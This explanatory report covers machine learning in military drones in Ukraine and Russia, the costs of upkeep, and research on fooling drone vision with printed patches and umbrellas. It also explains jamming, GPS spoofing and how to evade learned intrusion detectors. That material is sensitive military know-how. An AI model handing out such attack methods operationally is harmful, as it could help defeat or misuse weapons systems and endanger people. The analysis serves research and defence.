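# Security and Maintenance Costs of Machine Learning in Military Drones

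## What does machine learning do on a military drone, and what does it cost after purchase?

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. In the war in Ukraine, drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most of these drones need a link to a pilot, who steers using the camera picture. Jamming, a hill or the curve of the Earth can cut that link, and a drone that loses it usually falls or drifts off course.

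Machine learning offers a way round the problem. It is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the software that interprets camera images uses deep learning, a kind of machine learning based on neural networks with many layers. With such software on board, a drone can keep to its route without satellite signals, or finish an attack after the pilot loses the video feed.

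The software also brings costs that a motor or a battery does not. An opponent can learn to fool it or copy it from a wreck, and it loses accuracy as the battlefield changes. An armed force keeps paying to deal with these problems long after it has bought the drone.

### One strike, from search to impact

The steps below describe a strike on a supply truck behind the front line. They come from several Ukrainian systems, and few drones perform all of them.

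The mission starts with a search. Reconnaissance drones send back more video than analysts can watch. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs a streaming service, VEZHA, with image-analysis models from a team called Avengers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study built on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes how the models move feeds with fighting or troop movements up the queue and leave empty fields at the bottom. People still do most of the classifying. When an analyst logs the truck, it appears on the map in Delta, the software that Ukrainian units share, and a strike crew can take the job. (Project Maven is the American counterpart for analysing such footage.)

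The strike drone then has to reach the area, perhaps without GPS. One method finds the drone's position by matching the camera picture to satellite images and terrain data that the crew loaded before take-off. An industry representative told CSIS that some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate this way, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Another method, visual odometry, estimates the drone's movement from how features on the ground shift between frames. It works only when the camera can pick out such features. The American maker Skydio could at first use its version only below 30 metres. It later raised the limit to 300 metres, partly with its own data and partly with traditional geometric methods, which don't rely on deep learning.

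An object detector may help near the target. It draws a box around each object in the picture and labels it by class. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module the size of a bar of soap whose detector covers infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. The company gives its lock-on range as 1 km.

A pilot using VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, enters a PIN before the flight, flies to the area manually, finds the truck on the video feed, confirms the target, and activates the lock. A tracker then locates the truck in each new video frame, and terminal guidance converts its position into steering commands. The pilot can still adjust the drone's course with a control stick while the link holds, and the drone continues on its own if the link fails. According to CSIS, the system will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily its weak spot. Such systems are still attractive because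 one maker says its module costs $50 to $100, and Ukrainian interviewees report three to four times as many successful strikes.

### Weights, detectors and trackers

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. In the notation of Jagannath, Jagannath and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

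h = A(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b a list of offsets and A a simple non-linear function. The result h goes into the next layer. At the start x holds the pixel values of a camera frame; at the end the output might be a box and the word "truck". "Model weights" usually means all the learned numbers together, offsets included.

Training sets those numbers, the network's weights. People first mark the trucks in a large collection of images. A training program then repeatedly runs the images through the network, measures how far the output is from the marks, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After engineers copy the weights to a drone, the weights normally stay the same until someone loads new ones. Without such an update, a detector trained on summer footage will use the same weights in winter.

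Most image networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the frame. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels over three colour channels has 27 weights and one offset, and the network applies the same 28 numbers everywhere in the frame. A single unit connected to every pixel of a 640-by-640 colour frame would need more than 1.2 million weights. Having fewer weights helps a detector fit on a computer that a small drone can carry.

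Russia's V2U, for example, is a strike drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg. According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, it carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running neural networks, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a published detector design. Bondar also writes that the V2U recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion and does not classify them by meaning. This seems slightly inconsistent with using YOLOv5, which normally attaches a class name to every box it draws around an object.

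A tracker can be much simpler. The older, hand-written kind stores a small patch of the image, T, at the moment of lock-on. In each new frame, I, it tries many shifts (u, v) and computes a mismatch score:

score(u, v) = Σ [I(x + u, y + v) − T(x, y)]²

The shift with the lowest score marks the target's new position. This program requires no training and has no weights for an opponent to steal. It also has no information about what a truck is, so if the truck passes behind a bush, the best match may be the bush.

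Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses a modest guidance system. After the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from the background and corrects the flight path. It does not sort objects into types such as tanks and trucks. Bondar calls this machine vision, but it is unclear from public descriptions how much of the software was trained and how much was written by hand. A fibre-optic cable between drone and pilot gives similar protection against jamming, but it adds weight and reduces payload and endurance.

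Many products combine the two approaches. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network repeatedly redraws the target's outline.

An attacker may know a model's weights, only its design, or neither. Engineers who recover a drone and read the weights from its memory have white-box knowledge. They can run the detector themselves and calculate which changes to an image would make it miss a truck. Opponents who can only watch what the drones attack have black-box knowledge. Someone who learns that a drone runs YOLOv5 falls in between, because they know the network's public design but not the weights that training produced.

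### Where the model runs, and on what aircraft

A model in a data centre can be large and serve several units at once, but computing power is still limited. Video arrives at 30 or more frames a second, with up to millions of pixels in each frame, so the VEZHA team reserves its after-the-fact analysis for the hardest footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video. People review the clear video from low-flying drones. Avengers found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single model for all footage.

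Drones need small models because the onboard computer must be light and cheap and must work without a connection. Ukrainian developers therefore train compact models on small datasets, and can also replace these models quickly. An onboard model is also more exposed than one on a server, because it travels towards the enemy on every flight while the server stays behind friendly lines.

The type of drone affects these costs. An attritable drone is cheap enough that its owner expects to lose it. Bondar gives the Molniya's initial price as about $300, compared with a common estimate of $50,000 for the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it attacks). Large reusable drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Russian Orion, fly long surveillance missions and can also carry out strikes.

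The small V2U has the advanced onboard computing that the most sophisticated models usually need. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered Orions found none, even though the Orion is a larger aircraft. Its maker, Kronshtadt, advertises AI mainly at the operator's workstation.

### What current systems do, and who chooses the target

Assessments of this field go out of date quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using such drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and reported that the cameras on small first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Based on interviews a few months earlier, CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 km. The higher figure probably describes the better cameras, and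 much of the evidence for it came from people who make or buy these systems.

AI terminal guidance is now widely used on Ukraine's drones. The newsletter Trench Art dates its spread to FPV drones from 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones from 2026. Middle-strike drones such as the Hornet and the RAM-2X reach supply lines more than 100 km away, and The Strategist, an Australian policy site, notes that their terminal lock reduces the effect of jamming. In July 2026 the news site DroneXL described the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone that Ukrainian units can order through state procurement. The operator designates a target from up to 1,000 metres away (the makers' figure), and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails.

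In all these Ukrainian examples, a person finds and chooses the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes the existing capabilities of tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual lock as "task-level autonomy". Some systems have less autonomy. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that has made a large share of the successful strikes on Russian refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but operators mostly steer the final approach. The software has not replaced the crew either, and CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical FPV strike.

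Russian practice is more mixed. A Lancet's crew selects the target from a ground station and sends its coordinates and image to the munition. One operator has described switching on an AI aid for the last moments of the attack, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a fast naval drone thought a human was steering the Lancet. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* lists a newer drone, the Geran-4 of 2026, as able to detect and strike targets on its own.

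The V2U is the clearest exception to human choice of targets. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in the summer of 2025 had mobile-network modems. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved a target during the flight. Bondar describes a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked.

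Whether that makes the V2U fully autonomous depends on the definition. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Two months later, *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote, held that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U came closest. By that paper's standard, a drone must plan its own route, find the target and decide how to strike, given only a goal. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon need only be able to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. On the evidence above, the V2U meets that test. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the American term is in dispute.

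### Four kinds of cost

Machine learning on a drone has four kinds of cost. Purchase covers the first model and the hardware to run it. Protection covers making the model harder to fool, hack or copy. Upkeep covers new data, retraining and retesting. Losses arise when the model fails or an opponent defeats it. On protection, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommended that the US Department of Defense pay for robust models, systems that combine several data sources, and support teams that respond to attacks on AI systems.

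Some of these costs arise once for each model, however many drones carry it. Others arise again with every aircraft.

| Cost | Fixed, per model | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Collecting and labelling images, training, first tests | Computer board, camera, installation |
| Protection | Work on robustness, encryption design, a response team | Secure storage, access codes, extra sensors |
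| Upkeep | New images, retraining, retesting | Loading the new weights |
| Loss | A model that an opponent has copied or learned to fool | The drone, its warhead and the missed target |

If F stands for all the fixed costs over a model's life, c for the cost on each aircraft and N for the number of aircraft, the average cost per aircraft, before any losses, is

c + F/N

Suppose F is $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. It adds $100 per drone when spread over 10,000 drones, the number of AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, and $5,000 per drone when spread over 200, about the size of Ukraine's order for the American V-BAT reconnaissance drone. Buying cheap drones in large numbers keeps the fixed cost per drone low, but $100 is still a third of the price of a basic Molniya.

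F also grows over time. If each update costs a tenth as much as the original model, ten updates double the total. Updates depend partly on human labour. Avengers needed volunteers and private companies to help label its images, and it checks each model on a separate validation set of images not used in training, including tanks under camouflage or behind anti-drone nets. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type. Its engineers then update every station remotely, which may be harder to do for drones stored in crates near the front.

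ZIR's engineers need several weeks to a month to integrate their kit with a new type of drone, because each type requires manual adjustment. A force that flies many types pays for this work once per type.

Losses vary the most. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If the cause was a random error, Russia lost one munition and one opportunity to hit the vehicle. But if the cause was a weakness in the model, every Lancet with the same weights would share it, and an opponent who found out what triggers it could keep exploiting it until Russian engineers changed the software.

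## Can an enemy fool a drone's vision outside the laboratory?

An opponent can try to make a drone's model err by designing an input for that purpose, which is called an adversarial attack. In one published example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after small changes to the photograph's pixels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) argues that armed forces should expect such attacks. Drones fly over ground that the enemy controls and has the time and motive to prepare.

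Many of the best-known images that fool vision models exist only as computer files. A drone's camera films real objects through dust and glare, from changing distances. Field tests so far suggest that printed patterns can fool a drone's vision at close range but mostly fail from the heights at which surveillance drones fly.

### Why a small change can mislead a network

Take a single unit connected to every pixel, and suppose that a high total of the weighted pixel values counts as evidence for "truck". Changing one pixel slightly barely moves the total. But someone who knows the weights can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the total. If there are n pixel values, each changes by ε, and the weights have a typical size m, the total falls by about

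ε × m × n

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the total by only

ε × m × √n

A 640-by-640 colour frame has 1.2 million values, so the designed change has about 1,100 times the effect of random noise that looks equally faint. A deep network consists of many such sums, and for small changes it often behaves roughly like a single one. This is why a detector can work with a grainy camera and still fail on a picture that looks clean to a person.

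An enemy on the ground normally has to change the scene the drone's camera records, because changing the image's pixels directly would take access to the drone's software or network. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with such access could do far more damage in other ways. One way to change the scene is to add a printed or painted pattern, usually called a patch. A patch covers only a small part of the picture, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like.

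### What happens to the pattern between the printer and the camera

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied three limits on a printed pattern. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, the pattern has to fit on a flat panel of the vehicle, and fine detail disappears with height. The loss of detail follows from the geometry of a camera. An object of width s at distance d has a width in the picture of

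p = f × s / d

pixels, where f is a constant of the camera. Doubling the distance halves the width and leaves a quarter of the area. When each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide, and any detail smaller than a pixel blurs into its surroundings. A slanted view also squashes the pattern, and sun or shade changes its colours.

The researchers measured these effects in a simulator, with a decal on the vehicle's roof and a model that the attacker knew completely. The model did segmentation, labelling every pixel as vehicle or background. With the camera almost overhead, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres, 7% at 40 to 50 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell as the camera moved away from vertical, from 29% within ten degrees to zero beyond sixty degrees. Light made less difference, with a success rate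 of 17% in the morning and 11% in the evening.

Object detectors, which are closer to what strike drones carry, were harder to fool. Against four of them, the designed decal never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. Much of the apparent success came simply from covering part of the vehicle, so results without an ordinary decal for comparison are easy to overrate.

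Shrestha and colleagues also found that designing a new pattern for each frame removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, which is one reason demonstration pictures can look so dramatic. A single pattern for all vehicles, heights and positions removed 6.5%, and only 3% when it had to be printable. An enemy painting a truck does not know in advance which frame a drone will record, so the figures for the general pattern are the relevant ones.

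Finally, the researchers printed decals and photographed them on two die-cast model vehicles, scaling the distances to match the simulated heights. None of the 21 attempts in that range succeeded, but the sample is too small to show that printing weakened the attack. The comparable success rate in simulation was 12%, and even if the true rate were 13%, all 21 attempts would fail about one time in twenty (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

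### RAND's Jeep in the desert

RAND had already tested patches with a full-size vehicle. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a professional photographer's drone followed and filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). On some runs the Jeep carried one or more patches. The team also laid patches on the ground along the route.

The experiment used three detectors with the same basic design but different training images: satellite pictures, overhead photographs of cars, and drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The attacker had complete knowledge of all three. This gave the attacker an advantage, although in a separate RAND test on small images, attacks worked nearly as well without such knowledge.

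The team first added the patches digitally to existing images, which cut detection to almost nothing for all three models. Printed patches had much less effect. At 100 feet, they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet, they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a technical paper on the same experiment, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) go further and call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". The two descriptions differ slightly, probably because most of the footage in the 22 videos came from 400 feet, where the patches had no effect.

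None of the three detectors had a "Jeep" category, and the one trained on satellite pictures often labelled the Jeep as a building, though all three located it in most frames when there was no patch. Hartnett and colleagues say they judged some results qualitatively and did not vary the conditions systematically. They also left out "edge models", the smaller networks made for low-power computers. Strike drones carry this kind of model, so the experiment is better evidence about surveillance footage analysed by a large model on a server than about strike drones.

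The 100-foot limit also applies only to that particular camera. The pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, and a zoom lens raises that number, so an analyst who zooms in to identify a truck also makes the pattern on its roof clearer. Fooling a camera with the same lens at 25,000 feet would take a pattern 250 times as wide as one that just works at 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft could take a pattern at least as large as a football field, which rules out hiding anything that moves.

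*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a later paper, reports effects from greater heights. It gives results for printed patches on three real cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres (130 feet) and from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet). The detector's confidence that an object was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The results table cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the field measurements may come from that study.

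This weakens the idea of a fixed limit at 100 feet, but it does not show that the detector missed the cars. A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold, and a score that falls by half may still pass. The attacker again had complete knowledge of the model, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. In the digital experiments, even a random pattern on the roof lowered the scores by 29%.

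In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked best, lowering confidence by 86%. In the field, a printed patch on the roof generally did better. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depended on exact placement, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the paper, because someone relying on the digital results alone would have chosen the method that generally did worse in the field.

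### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long. Suppose that it works in 99% of video frames. The detector then finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, so the average wait for a detection is

1 / 0.01 = 100 frames

At 30 frames a second, this is 3.3 seconds. They write that a good program could build an accurate track of the vehicle from detections at that rate.

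The figure rests on the assumption, stated in an endnote to the report, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. This is rarely true of video. A truck driving at 36 km/h moves only 33 cm between consecutive frames, and the height, angle and light hardly change. If the patch hides the truck in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next.

In a simple model of this effect, the patch's result can change only once every T seconds. Within each period, the patch either works in every frame or fails in every frame, and the chance of failure is still 1%. The average wait for a failure is then about 100 × T seconds, and the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99 to the power 10/T.

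| How often the luck changes | Average wait for a detection | Chance of staying hidden for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| Every second | 100 seconds | 90% |
| Every 10 seconds | about 17 minutes | 99% |

The patch works in 99% of frames in every row. The periods of one and ten seconds are only illustrations, but real errors probably come in runs. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, success depended heavily on height and angle, which change little from one frame to the next. RAND's own patches had some effect up to about 100 feet and none above it. A hovering drone could therefore miss a vehicle for a long time, while one that circles or changes height gets a new chance to detect it more often.

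A few scattered detections are also useful only if the software connects them. The RAND report describes how an Uber test car's software failed to do this in 2018, when the car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it threw away the record of her earlier movement.

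So if a patch works 99% of the time, 3.3 seconds is close to the best case for the side with the drone. But no printed patch in the Jeep test came anywhere near 99%. RAND's argument about range is stronger.

### The umbrella that pulls drones closer

An attacker may have aims other than making a vehicle disappear. Some drones use a tracker to follow a person automatically, flying so that the tracker's box around the person stays the same size. By the formula above, a shrinking box normally means the person is getting further away, so the drone flies forward.

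*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, describes an attack that exploits this rule with a patterned umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone. If the attack works, the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern, and the drone moves closer until the box returns to its original size. If the box shrinks to half the person's height, the drone closes to about half its original distance. The researchers measured success at three distances: 9 metres, where a net gun can catch the drone; 6 metres, where a projector can interfere with its cameras; and half a metre, where the person can hit it with the umbrella.

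They first tested four tracking models that they knew completely, on a drone they had built themselves. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box was back to its starting size. The team repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

Every umbrella brought the drone to within 9 metres in every trial. All but one did the same for 6 metres, and the exception succeeded in six trials out of seven. These figures overstate the umbrellas' effect, because some trials began inside the 9-metre limit. The half-metre result is more informative. For two of the models, the researchers had made a special version of the pattern designed to keep working as the drone approaches. Both of these umbrellas brought the drone to within half a metre every time, which the ordinary versions never did. However, the trials used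 the same location and person as the videos used to design the patterns, and the drone was carried by hand, which leaves out wind, momentum and the delays of a real flight.

The tests on commercial drones did involve flying, and each drone flew ten times. These were black-box attacks because the team had no access to the models inside the drones.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
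|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, and eight with about 44% to 97%. But the effect looks real, because the researchers could watch the tracking box on the DJI controller's screen shrink to a patch of the umbrella while the drone descended at 2.5 metres a second and flew forward at 5.

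Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones. Most did not transfer, meaning that they did not work against a model other than the one they were designed for. These failures suggest that not just any umbrella pattern will fool a drone.

Xie and colleagues found the same difficulty in digital tests. They scored each pattern by the share of video frames in which the box shrank past a threshold, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The special patterns scored 54% on average against the models they were designed for but 4% against other models, where the ordinary versions scored 13%. The pattern that fooled the commercial drones, an ordinary version with a shape like a standing person, scored 18%. An attacker who doesn't know the model may therefore have to accept a cruder, ordinary pattern, which never brought the drone all the way in during the white-box trials.

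The researchers also tried an umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning to make. They tested it only on recorded video, where it scored 36% when the person and the place matched the photograph. With a new person in a new place, it scored 13%, compared with 34% for the designed patterns. The main advantage of the designed pattern is that its maker doesn't need to know in advance who will carry it and where.

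### How both results can be right

RAND concluded that the threat was smaller than academic research implied, while the FlyTrap team concluded that it was urgent. Their experiments differed in most of the important conditions.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Some effect up to about 30 m, none from there to 120 m | 2 to 12 m in the trials |
| Software under attack | Detector, which searches each frame afresh | Tracker, which follows one target |
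| Goal | Hide a vehicle | Make a person seem smaller |
| Viewing angle | The drone's crew chooses it | The attacker points the umbrella at the drone |

The two studies found similar limits on range. RAND's was 100 feet, or about 30 metres. In phone videos, the umbrella patterns worked well at distances under 20 metres, and a few still had some effect at 30 or 40 metres.

The tasks differ more. To hide a vehicle, a patch has to suppress every box the detector might draw around it, in almost every frame, while the umbrella has to produce only one wrong box. The tracker then searches for the target near the last box, which helps the attacker because an error in one frame carries over into the next. This carryover is also direct evidence against treating errors in successive frames as independent, at least for trackers.

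Neither experiment reproduces a strike. A drone with terminal guidance is already flying at its target, so the people in the target gain nothing by pulling it closer. They would want its lock to shift to one side. Earlier researchers moved trackers' bounding boxes in this way, but they used television screens, sheets of paper or projectors, which Xie and colleagues consider impractical outdoors.

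A pattern that works only within the last 30 metres also has little time to turn the drone aside, because a drone at 20 metres a second covers that distance in a second and a half. A small error could still save a tank if it makes the drone miss the tank's weak spot. The drones most exposed to this kind of attack are probably small quadcopters that follow people at close range.

Clothing may also give people some protection from detection. In *AdvTiles* (2026), pedestrians wearing a pattern designed to fool person detectors evaded them more than 90% of the time from most directions. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on the detectors, so a machine may easily find a soldier whose uniform is hard for a human observer to see.

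Patterns designed to fool a model can also fail against people, who tend to notice them easily. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage for drone reconnaissance that is meant to deceive both by blending into the surroundings while still misleading the model, and it reports large drops in detection by several detectors. Deceiving both matters because in most of the Ukrainian systems described earlier, a person looks at the video and chooses the target. A bright pattern that hides a soldier from the software could attract the pilot's attention.

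### Tyres on bombers and paint on ships

Russian forces appear to have camouflaged aircraft against machine vision. A satellite picture from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres across its wings and the top of its fuselage. By October 2024 the practice had spread to Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing.

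Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the best-known explanation. In remarks quoted by The Defense Post, she said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This seems plausible, because a detector trained on pictures of clean wings may do badly when dark circles break up the outline.

But the tyres may not have been meant to fool drones, or neural networks at all. DroneXL presents them as a defence against drones, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the same remarks by Moore as confirmation that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare the camera's view with a stored picture. This method is older than deep learning and resembles the simple tracker described earlier. Tyres raise the mismatch score because the aircraft no longer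 looks like the stored picture. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* adds that they may also break up the aircraft's heat signature.

In a similar case at sea, Russia's Black Sea Fleet painted large parts of its warships black at about the time Ukraine began using the Storm Shadow cruise missile. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* judges that the paint was very likely meant to break up the ships' outlines and so confuse the missile's target recognition.

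Satellite pictures show that Russian crews covered aircraft, but determining whether this worked would require comparing hits by the same weapon on covered and uncovered aircraft. The footage of the Lancet that hit a pile of debris also doesn't show whether a decoy caused the miss.

Both the tyres and the paint changed how the target looked, and the crews could get them easily. Neither required access to the opponent's model or a pattern computed from its weights.

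### Why plain concealment is often cheaper

RAND's main practical conclusion, reported by Zhang and colleagues, is that an opponent who wants to hide something often has cheaper and more effective options than an adversarial attack. Hartnett and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. A carefully designed sticker might cause a self-driving car to miss the sign, but so would covering the sign with a plastic sheet or knocking it down.

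A Russian military blogger who posted a picture of a tyre-covered Su-34 bomber called for light shelters or canopies at the airfields closest to Ukraine. A canopy hides the aircraft from a neural network, an image-matching missile and a human analyst, and nobody has to redesign it when the opponent updates the network.

RAND measured this difference in one experiment, although with sound instead of pictures. A model that identified speakers by voice was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered its accuracy to 70%, while adding ordinary static lowered it to 56% and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The sophisticated attack was at a slight disadvantage because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. But the simpler methods required no knowledge of the model.

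Decoys have the opposite aim of producing detections where there is nothing worth hitting. RAND did not test them. It notes that a flood of false detections could keep human reviewers busy until they stop trusting the system, though every decoy the reviewers recognise also becomes a training example for the next version of the model.

Cheap measures can fail quickly for the same reason. In another RAND experiment, the team simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. A detector's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 on a scale from 0 to 100. After the team retrained the detector on images that included the reflectors, its score rose to 56.

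## How are drones hacked, and does machine learning make it easier or harder?

An opponent can also attack a drone without appearing in front of its camera. The drone depends on a radio link, satellite signals, a ground station and software, which together make up its attack surface, and an attacker can try to interfere with any of them. Machine learning makes jamming and false navigation signals less effective, because the drone can do more on its own. But it also gives attackers models, image collections, code libraries and frequent updates to tamper with.

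Most documented attacks on drones have not involved machine learning. Militants in Iraq watched unencrypted video from drones, malware spread at an American drone base, and hackers shut down servers that supplied software for Russian-operated drones. The main exception came in December 2024, when attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into a popular computer vision package.

### The radio link

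An attacker can block a drone's radio link, listen to it or send false commands over it. Blocking is the simplest. Many small drones use the same unlicensed radio bands as Wi-Fi. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* that even a jammer of moderate power can cut the connection on these bands. The drone then hovers, flies home or lands, depending on its settings.

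Distance favours the jammer. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas

jammer's signal / pilot's signal = (J / P) × (D / d)²

where J and P are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, D is the distance from the pilot to the drone and d the distance from the jammer to the drone. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer stands beside the target and the pilot is 10 km away from it. When the drone has 500 metres left to fly, the jammer's signal is 19² = 361 times as strong as the pilot's. A radio that hops among 50 channels forces a jammer that can't follow the hops to spread its power over all of them, but the jammer is still about seven times as strong on each.

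The link is weakest in the last stretch of the flight, where terminal guidance takes over. The ability to hold a lock after the link fails is probably the clearest security benefit of putting vision software on a drone. It doesn't require deep learning, since a simple hand-written tracker can also do it.

An attacker can get a drone's video by intercepting its link. In December 2008, American forces captured a Shiite militant in Iraq whose laptop held recordings from US drones, and they found more recordings in July 2009. The militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Part of the link was unencrypted. A senior defence official quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* said there was no evidence that militants had jammed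 the Predator drones' signals or taken control of them.

American officers had discussed the missing encryption in 2004 and 2005. They mainly worried that someone might alter the video before it reached commanders, and officials assumed that insurgents lacked the skill to exploit the flaw. Altered video is a bigger problem once a model sorts the footage. An attacker who can replace the feed can change every pixel directly, without the limits of printing and distance that defeated most patches. Encryption alone may not prevent this, so the receiver also needs a way to check who sent the video and whether anyone changed it.

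An attacker can take control of a drone by sending it false commands. Sharifi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers broke the outdated encryption on a drone's Wi-Fi link and inserted their own commands. A drone that accepts no commands in flight, like the V2Us without modems, is immune to this attack.

### Satellite navigation

Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so an attacker can transmit fake ones, which is called spoofing. If the fake signals make a drone appear to be 500 metres east of its true position, its autopilot will fly 500 metres west to correct the apparent error. Most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints and return home, according to Sharifi and colleagues. Jamming and spoofing therefore work well together, because a drone that loses its link to jamming may try to fly home using the fake signals.

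A drone that navigates by matching the ground to stored images doesn't need GPS. To mislead it, an attacker would have to change the landscape or tamper with the image files before take-off. Darkness, snow and featureless ground may also make the method fail without an attacker. A cheaper option is for the operator to switch off GPS and steer by video, which works as long as the link holds.

### Fooling the alarm

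Machine learning can also help detect attacks. An intrusion detector is a program that monitors a drone's sensor readings and network traffic and raises an alarm when they look wrong. If the detector is a learned model, an attacker can try to fool it the same way they would a vision model.

Asif, Rahman and colleagues, in *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe how this works for GPS. One type of detector is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal flight data. It reproduces unfamiliar data badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. An attacker who knows the model looks for the smallest change δ to the GPS data that satisfies

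detector(GPS + δ) ≠ detector(GPS), with the size of δ at most ε

The limit ε keeps the change subtle, but it also restricts the attacker, because the false position has to get past the detector and still move the drone far enough to matter. An attacker might overcome this restriction by letting small errors build up over time.

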